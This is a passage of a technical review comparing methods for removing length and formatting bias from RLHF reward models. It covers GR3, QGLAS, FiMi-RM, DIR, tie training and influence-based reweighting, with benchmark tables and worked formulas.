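A fixed length limit also has the pooling problem, because the same limit applies to every prompt. With a small reasoning model, a limit of about 4,000 tokens barely affected accuracy on MATH500 (86.5%, compared with 87.2% under ordinary GRPO), but it lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 32.5% on AIME 2024, a set of much harder competition problems.

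Measuring length relative to the group avoids setting one limit for all questions, but the results depend on how the difference is scaled. One earlier method divides each response's difference from the average length by the group's standard deviation. On easy questions, the responses become almost equally long, so the standard deviation approaches zero and a difference of a few tokens changes the reward a lot. In Li and colleagues' tests, this method cut accuracy on MATH500 to 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on how strongly it was applied.

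### Multiplicative rescaling

Li and colleagues' own method, GR3 (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the response's length ℓ and the group's average length ℓ̄:

R̂ = R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. If both responses have an original reward of 0.9, the longer one ends up 0.135 lower. If both have an original reward of 0.1, the difference is only 0.015, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

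α should be small enough that a response with the group's highest reward and average length does not get a rescaled reward below the group's average. Otherwise, training would discourage a typical good answer. The chosen α is the largest that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups during a short trial.

The table shows the results for chat, with the benchmark score before the slash and the average number of tokens after it. The AlpacaEval score is the length-controlled win rate.

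| Language model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 / 1,139 | 85.8 / 2,374 | 85.9 / 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 40.1 / 737 | 33.9 / 1,993 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 50.2 / 778 | 53.5 / 1,670 | 55.8 / 765 |

Li and colleagues did not control for length on Arena-Hard-Auto, so a judge biased toward long answers would have favoured the GRPO models. GR3 still matched or beat them with just over half as many tokens, which is strong evidence that most of the added length was unnecessary.

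For chat, α was only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.1% more of its reward than one of average length. This small penalty probably matters because of how the reward is built. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer from the response's score and apply the logistic function σ. Early in training, two responses that score 0 and 1 points above the reference have rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, and the length penalty is negligible beside that difference. Later, two responses that score 6 and 7 points above it have rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9991. Doubling the length then lowers the reward by almost as much as the one-point difference in quality. This fits the observation that answers first grew longer during training and then became shorter again.

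### How rescaling differs from subtracting a bias

Subtraction aims to cancel the reward model's length bias. GR3 instead adds a preference for shorter answers without estimating that bias, so it would change even an unbiased reward model's scores. If the reward model already penalised long answers, GR3 would increase the penalty.

Rescaling also requires a meaningful zero, which raw reward-model scores lack. With α = 0.33, a raw score of −2 becomes −1.5 for a response of average length and −1.2 for one twice as long, so the longer response ranks higher. Adding 10 to both raw scores before rescaling reverses the order. The logistic function solves this by making every score positive, but the choice of reference answer then affects how strongly length counts. Subtraction avoids the problem because a constant added to every score cancels in the margin between two responses.

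GR3 needs no bias curve. It recomputes the average length for every group, so the average can't become outdated the way a stored curve can. GR3 also never compares lengths across prompts.

### A second test of GR3

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GR3 can reduce quality when the reward comes from a reward model. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts with the same Skywork reward model and measured how much of the improvement from ordinary training remained under length control. GR3 kept 75.5% of the improvement with answers about a third shorter. NVIDIA's group relative length control (GRLC), which adds length terms to the reward, kept 74.9%. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 70.2% and 68.3%.

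One cause is that changing the reward of one response changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.75, with an average of 0.79. The second is slightly above average, so training reinforces it. If the third is short and gets a bonus of 0.06, the average rises to 0.81. The second response is now below average, so training discourages it even though its own reward has not changed.

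Weng and colleagues counted such reversals by applying GR3 to stored responses. GR3 reversed the sign of 5.1% of advantages when the rewards came from the reward model, and of 18.6% and 11.5% when they came from two kinds of automated judge. When they converted the same rewards to 0 or 1, fewer than 1% changed sign. They then retrained with GR3 but set every reversed advantage to zero. This raised the retained improvement from 75.5% to 86.8% with almost no change in response length, which suggests that reversals explain a good part of the loss, but not all of it.

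Their alternative, QGLAS (quality-gated length advantage shaping), computes the advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage response. The bonus is smaller when the positive-advantage responses differ clearly in quality. No advantage can change sign, and longer good responses receive no penalty. QGLAS kept 102.0% of the improvement for Qwen3-4B and 98.4% for GLM-4.7-Flash, again with answers about a third shorter.

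The results conflict less with Li and colleagues' than they seem to. In Weng and colleagues' setup, ordinary training had lengthened Qwen3-4B's output only from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and GR3 cut it to 2,824, about a quarter below its length before training. They used α = 0.3 for this, more than 200 times Li and colleagues' value for chat. Cutting output that far below its original length is harder than preventing growth and more likely to remove useful content.

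### Substitution of one bias for another

Correcting for length leaves the reward model's other flaws in place, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that training may then exploit them more. GRPO can cause this directly because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose those rewards vary for three independent reasons, with standard deviations of 0.64 for length, 0.60 for quality and 0.48 for the use of lists, which combine to give a standard deviation of 1. Removing the length part reduces the total to 0.77. Dividing by 0.77 instead of 1 increases the influence of both remaining parts on the advantage by 30%, from 0.60 to 0.78 for quality and from 0.48 to 0.62 for lists. The correction helps, but the model also learns more quickly to write lists. Versions of GRPO that omit the division, including the one Weng and colleagues used, avoid this effect.

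Correlations between features can strengthen or weaken the substitution of one for another. Long responses often contain lists, so a length correction also removes some of the incentive to use them. If two features rarely occur together, penalizing one can push responses towards the other.

The online experiments give only indirect evidence. Weng and colleagues' models improved greatly at creative writing but got worse on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0% to 40.1% under ordinary training. Shortening responses by about a third did not restore its accuracy, which fell further to 39.0% with QGLAS and 36.6% with GR3. Most of the drop occurred without any length control, so it is not a case of substitution, but it shows that excess length was not the only problem with training on this reward.

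Training can also reintroduce a bias that was corrected in the reward. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) divided the reward by the square root of the response's length to counter length bias, but answers from Qwen2.5-7B still grew from 1,989 to 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 under GRPO. This is probably because GIFT's training objective also contains the log-ratio between the trained and the original model's probabilities, summed over all tokens, which Wang says implicitly favours longer responses. The trained model's AlpacaEval win rate was 72.4%, but only 48.8% when controlled for length.

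Researchers could test directly whether a length correction leads a language model to substitute other features for length by training the same model with and without the correction and comparing how often each version uses lists, bold type, confident wording and flattery. Li et al. and Weng et al. evaluated their models mainly by length and benchmark scores, which could miss a shift from length to formatting, especially if the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to formatted answers.

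## Retraining and data-based fixes compared

A post-hoc correction can only adjust the scores a reward model already produces. If the model never learned to tell a sound proof from a subtly wrong one, subtracting a length bonus won't add that ability. Retraining could add it, because once favouring long answers no longer lowers the loss, the model has to learn other properties that predict people's choices. Researchers have tried retraining with new loss functions and with new or reweighted preference data.

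### Modelling the length bias during training

ODIN, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), was an early method of this kind. It gives the reward model two linear heads instead of one and trains the sum of their outputs to predict the annotators' choices. Extra terms in the loss encourage one head's output to correlate with length and discourage the other's from doing so. After training, the developer discards the length head. ODIN measures the dependence on length with the Pearson correlation, and Zhao and colleagues object that this assumes a linear relation.

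FiMi-RM, which Zhao and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026, learns the shape of the relation in three stages.

1. Train a reward model on preference pairs in the usual way, length bias included.
2. Train a small second network, f, whose only input is the length c of a response. It converts the length into 32 numbers and predicts the reward model's score from them. Its loss is −|ρ(r, f(c))|, where ρ is the Pearson correlation, so it learns whichever curve follows the scores most closely.
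3. Continue training the reward model with the usual loss plus |ρ(r, f(c))|. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so that f keeps up with the changing scores.

The average score at each length, E[r | c], is the function of length that correlates most strongly with the score. FiMi-RM therefore estimates the same curve as LOWESS, and that curve combines the bias b(c) with any real advantage m(c) of longer answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal correlation may not be zero, because people often prefer detailed answers. LOWESS subtracts the whole curve, whereas FiMi-RM keeps the preference loss during the correction. If length helps predict the annotators' choices, that loss discourages flattening the curve completely.

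The correlation also has the pooling problem, since each batch contains responses to many prompts. The reward model could reduce the correlation by lowering all its scores for prompts that call for long answers. This would not change the margins between responses to the same prompt, so the length bias among those responses would remain.

The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or, in some cases, falls slightly. A fixed penalty per token cannot match this shape. Zhao and colleagues also count Huang and colleagues' method among those that assume a linear relation, but LOWESS can follow this bend if its window is narrow enough.

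The next table compares FiMi-RM with the two older methods on the same base models and data. It lists accuracy first for pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer, then for pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Length-controlled win rates come before ordinary ones. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Method | Accuracy, longer / shorter preferred | Best-of-8 win rates | DPO win rates |
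|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80.7 / 56.9 | 68.3 / 73.8 | 58.6 / 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 79.8 / 59.0 | 69.2 / 74.5 | 57.7 / 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.6 / 59.5 | 71.4 / 75.6 | 58.9 / 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 73.6 / 65.7 | 72.6 / 76.4 | 62.2 / 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 80.9 / 47.6 | 62.9 / 65.8 | 57.4 / 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Length penalty | 79.4 / 51.8 | 62.7 / 65.6 | 57.8 / 60.0 |
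| Gemma-2-9B | ODIN | 76.8 / 56.7 | 63.5 / 65.2 | 58.0 / 61.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FiMi-RM | 69.1 / 66.4 | 66.7 / 67.8 | 59.5 / 61.6 |

FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair and did not reverse the preference. It also raised the ordinary win rate in all four comparisons, although the answers became 15% to 32% shorter. The higher win rate is good evidence of an improvement because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. LOWESS usually lowered the ordinary win rate in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments.

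The comparison is limited by its mild length penalty, which shortened the answers that best-of-8 selected with the Qwen reward model only from 638 to 620 characters. A larger penalty might have done better, and so might LOWESS, which was not tested. The trained language models were also weak. The FiMi-RM versions scored 4.82 and 3.99 on MT-Bench, up from 4.44 and 3.53 without a correction, while Shinoda and colleagues' models scored between 7 and 8.2.

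### Training against information about length

FiMi-RM removes a relation between length and the final score. In December 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a stricter method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), which removes information about length from the hidden state behind the score. DIR relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike the Pearson correlation, mutual information detects relations of any shape.

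Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for a large network, so DIR uses an upper bound. For each preference pair i, let bᵢ be 1 if the chosen response is longer and 0 if it is not, and let Δhᵢ be the difference between the hidden states of the two responses. A small classifier q predicts bᵢ from Δhᵢ. Training alternates between improving this classifier and changing the reward model to reduce

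preference loss + λ · (1/B) Σᵢ [ log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ) ]

Here B is the number of pairs in the batch. The expression in brackets is large when the classifier gives a pair's own label a much higher probability than labels taken from other pairs. It is zero on average when the hidden states contain nothing the classifier can use. (The published formula has a minus sign before this term, which would encourage length information, but the text makes clear that the aim is to minimise it.) The label records only which response is longer, so a difference of 10 tokens counts as much as one of 1,000.

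Li and colleagues trained their reward models on Skywork data. DIR lowered the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468, a modest change for such a direct intervention. They then trained two language models with PPO and compared DIR with a length penalty of 0.001, the same rate Huang and colleagues used, and with ALBM, an earlier retraining method that adjusts the reward according to the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

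| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 57.72 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

For the first model, most of DIR's advantage over the baseline comes from one benchmark, the trivia test TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 55.86%. Without TriviaQA, DIR's average gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9, and the length penalty's average loss grows from 1.5 points to 3.5. The penalty lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 83.9% to 76.0% and on instruction following from 72.8% to 65.5%. Li and colleagues tested only this one penalty rate, which may have been unsuitable for their reward model.

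DIR can target any feature that someone can label. In one test of flattery, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training data, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the wrong answers in a test set. Ordinary training reached 82.6% accuracy on this set. DIR reached 88.6% when it targeted flattery alone, but 84.4% when it also targeted length.

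In the formatting experiment, deleting the false pairs removed the preference for bold type and lists, but the average over four parts of RewardBench fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that deleting biased examples harms learning. But the false labels made up about 2% of the data, and it is hard to see why removing them would do harm. Differences between training runs may be a better explanation. If so, DIR's 88.7% on the same test is also uncertain.

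### Recovering the factors behind a text

Ng and colleagues offer a stronger theoretical guarantee. Their method first learns a representation of each text that contains only the hidden factors independent of a stand-in for the bias, such as length. It then trains a reward model on this representation. If the first step succeeds, this method, unlike subtracting b(c), ensures that changing the spurious factors can't change the score, whatever the shape of their effect and whether or not it depends on the prompt.

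The proof requires the stand-in to influence the spurious factors strongly enough that any event involving them has a different probability for at least two values of the stand-in. Otherwise, the hidden factors may influence each other in any pattern. The version of the theorem that needs no stand-in also requires every annotator to respond to every genuine factor, so even one annotator who ignores accuracy violates this condition.

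These theorems describe what is possible with a correct model of the data. But Ng and colleagues estimate the factors by variational inference, which is approximate, so the guarantee may not hold for the trained network.

### Pairs that contradict the shortcut

The remaining methods keep the ordinary loss and change the training comparisons. Across open preference data sets, the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to figures that *Patterning in Practice* cites. A developer can offset the imbalance by adding pairs in which the response with the favoured feature, such as greater length, is worse. OffsetBias, by Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), is a data set of this kind. The reward model trained with it gives scores that hardly correlate with length, but it may penalise complexity.

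The Skywork-V2 reward models were trained on a much larger curated dataset of 26 million pairs, which their developers selected from a pool of 40 million. The models did very well on RM-Bench but penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' tests. The curation may have caused the penalty, but there is no version trained on uncurated data for comparison. Even so, a developer can't assume that training on corrected data will produce an unbiased model.

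Tie training avoids favouring either side. In Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, the added pairs consist of two equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each response is labelled the winner half the time. If m is the margin between them, the average loss on such a pair is

−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The loss is 0.69 when the margin m is 0 and 1.55 when m is 3 or −3, so training pushes the margin towards zero. The two responses are equal in genuine quality, so the model can shrink the margin only by relying less on the spurious features.

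The theory treats the score as a weighted sum of features and assumes small margins. Suppose the spurious feature is length and is unrelated to quality. Let μ be the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, and let v be the average squared difference. Training then gives length a weight proportional to μ / v. More pairs of the same kind only make the estimate of this number more precise. If ties make up a share t of the data and their average squared difference in length is T, the weight becomes proportional to

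(1 − t) · μ / [ (1 − t) · v + t · T ]

With 30% ties and T = v, the weight on length falls by 30%. If tied responses differ in length twice as much as ordinary pairs do, T is 4v and the weight on length falls by 63%. The weight on quality stays the same in both cases.

Moya and colleagues conclude that preference training "generically" gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data. Their equations, however, show that this weight is zero with unlimited data if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and depend only on a weighted sum of genuine features. This holds however strongly the spurious features are correlated with quality. The problem arises when these conditions don't hold, for instance because annotators prefer long answers.

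In a blog post about the paper, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, the researchers describe a test in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number had a 0.99 correlation with quality. When the researchers reversed this correlation in the test, accuracy was 64% after ordinary DPO. It rose to 87% when 30% of the training data were ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, and to 77% when the ties differed little in those details. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed at 91% to 92%.

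Tests on a small neural network showed that more data may not help. When the correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy was about 25%, worse than guessing, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, its accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs.

Tie training doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them, but someone must recognise when two responses are equally good. A commenter on the post objected that people often can't observe real quality and can only judge how good something looks after careful inspection. The researchers agreed that tie training can't improve on that judgement. With length bias, an annotator who likes long answers may rate a long answer equal to a short one that is slightly better.

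### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, ranks ties by the absolute margin that an already trained model gives them. If the model scores both responses equally, there is nothing to correct. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m / 2), where m is the margin, so it grows with the size of the margin.

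In a similar hotel task, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The researchers could guarantee near-equal quality because they created the ties by changing known features. With natural data, a large margin may also mean that the responses are not really tied, so the same rule would select mislabelled pairs. The researchers list constructing reliable ties as an open problem.

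### Reweighting by measured influence

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, calculates how much weight each existing pair should have, without adding data. The researchers applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and the Skywork preference data.

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its weights. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench.
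3. For each training pair, calculate the covariance between its loss and the loss on each split. With the sign reversed, this estimates how the loss on the split would respond if the pair had more weight in training. The paper calls this number a susceptibility.
4. Choose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and solve for the weights that would produce it.
5. Train again on the reweighted pairs.

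The first version of the target used the three splits unchanged. The second also divided each split by the benchmark's five subject areas, which gave fifteen losses to control. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
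| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, whereas the paper's cruder reweighting by length had reversed it. But the weights were chosen to change these RM-Bench scores, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer test, and accuracy on it fell with both versions.

Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could look for the causes of side effects. The first version did badly on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. They traced most of this problem to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause with a further experiment, and designed the second target accordingly. The weights also worked for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer may not need to repeat the compute-intensive sampling for every model.

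The paper compares its gain on Hard with SteerRM's 10.3-point gain on Tulu 3 without retraining, but the two results come from different base models, so they do not show which method is better.

### Costs and requirements

| Approach | New training | Preference labels | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, LOWESS | None | None | A measurable feature |
| Null-space projection | None | Only to tune the strength | Pairs that contrast the feature |
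| FiMi-RM | One run with a second small network | Yes | A measurable feature |
| DIR | One run with a small classifier | Yes | A label for the feature in each pair |
| Ng and colleagues' method | Two stages | Yes | A stand-in for the bias, or varied annotators |
| Tie training | One run | Yes | Pairs of equal quality |
| Susceptibility reweighting | Two runs and sampling | Yes | A labelled benchmark that reveals the bias |

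Post-hoc correction requires by far the least compute. LOWESS takes seconds on a CPU once the scores exist, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs. Post-hoc correction is also the only option for someone who can obtain scores but not weights or training data. If a correction is too strong, a developer can change it immediately, but changing a retrained model requires another training run. However, a retrained model scores each new response directly, without a stored curve or an edit.

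Methods that target a named feature can miss a bias nobody thought of. Tie training and susceptibility reweighting depend less on a list of features, but they need reliable ties or a benchmark in which the bias shows up. No method in the table would correct a bias shared by the annotators, the ties and the benchmark.

Retraining can, in principle, correct biases that depend on the prompt better than subtraction can. A reward model can learn that length matters in an essay but not in a yes-or-no answer, while a single subtracted curve applies the same length correction to both. But changing the loss doesn't guarantee that the model will learn this difference. ODIN and FiMi-RM penalise a correlation across all prompts, so they don't distinguish prompts where length is useful from those where it isn't.

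There is little evidence that retraining teaches a reward model something new. FiMi-RM changed overall accuracy by −0.4 points for one model and +0.9 for the other. The Normal split of RM-Bench is a more specific test because its right and wrong answers have the same style, so removing a style bonus should make little difference. When Li and colleagues targeted length alone in the two versions of their flattery data, accuracy on this split fell by 0.4 points in one and rose by 2.1 in the other. When they also targeted flattery, it rose by about 2 points in both. Susceptibility reweighting changed it by −1.5 or +0.6 points. Most of the measured benefit so far seems to come from removing the bias, which post-hoc methods also attempt.

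Retraining and post-hoc correction can both overcorrect. Retraining against a correlation with length can suppress useful detail for the same reason that subtracting a fitted curve can. The preference loss provides some protection against this during retraining, but if annotators are biased, it also preserves part of the bias. Post-hoc correction has no such protection unless the developer tunes its strength on labelled pairs.

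### Combining the approaches

A developer can apply a post-hoc correction to a retrained model, because neither LOWESS nor projection requires the model to have been trained in the ordinary way. Fein and colleagues partly tested this when they corrected models whose developers had already curated the data. On average, projection left a weaker correlation between score and length within prompts than LOWESS did. Any correlation that remains after retraining is more likely to reflect real quality, so subtracting all of it is riskier. A developer should measure the remaining bias with controlled pairs before applying a correction.

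Ties could be used to measure the bias. In the additive model, two equally good responses have the same underlying reward, so the margin between them is exactly b(c₁) − b(c₂). A pool of tied responses that differ in length could therefore be used to estimate the bias curve without confusing it with quality, and the estimate could then be subtracted without retraining. *Selective Tie Learning* uses the same margins only to choose training data.

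Apparently no study has yet made a like-for-like comparison of LOWESS or null-space projection with these retraining methods. The FiMi-RM and DIR studies each included a fixed length penalty, the simplest post-hoc correction, but at only one strength. A fair test would start from one reward model and one set of preference pairs, tune every method on the same held-out labels, and compare the results within prompts and after training a language model.
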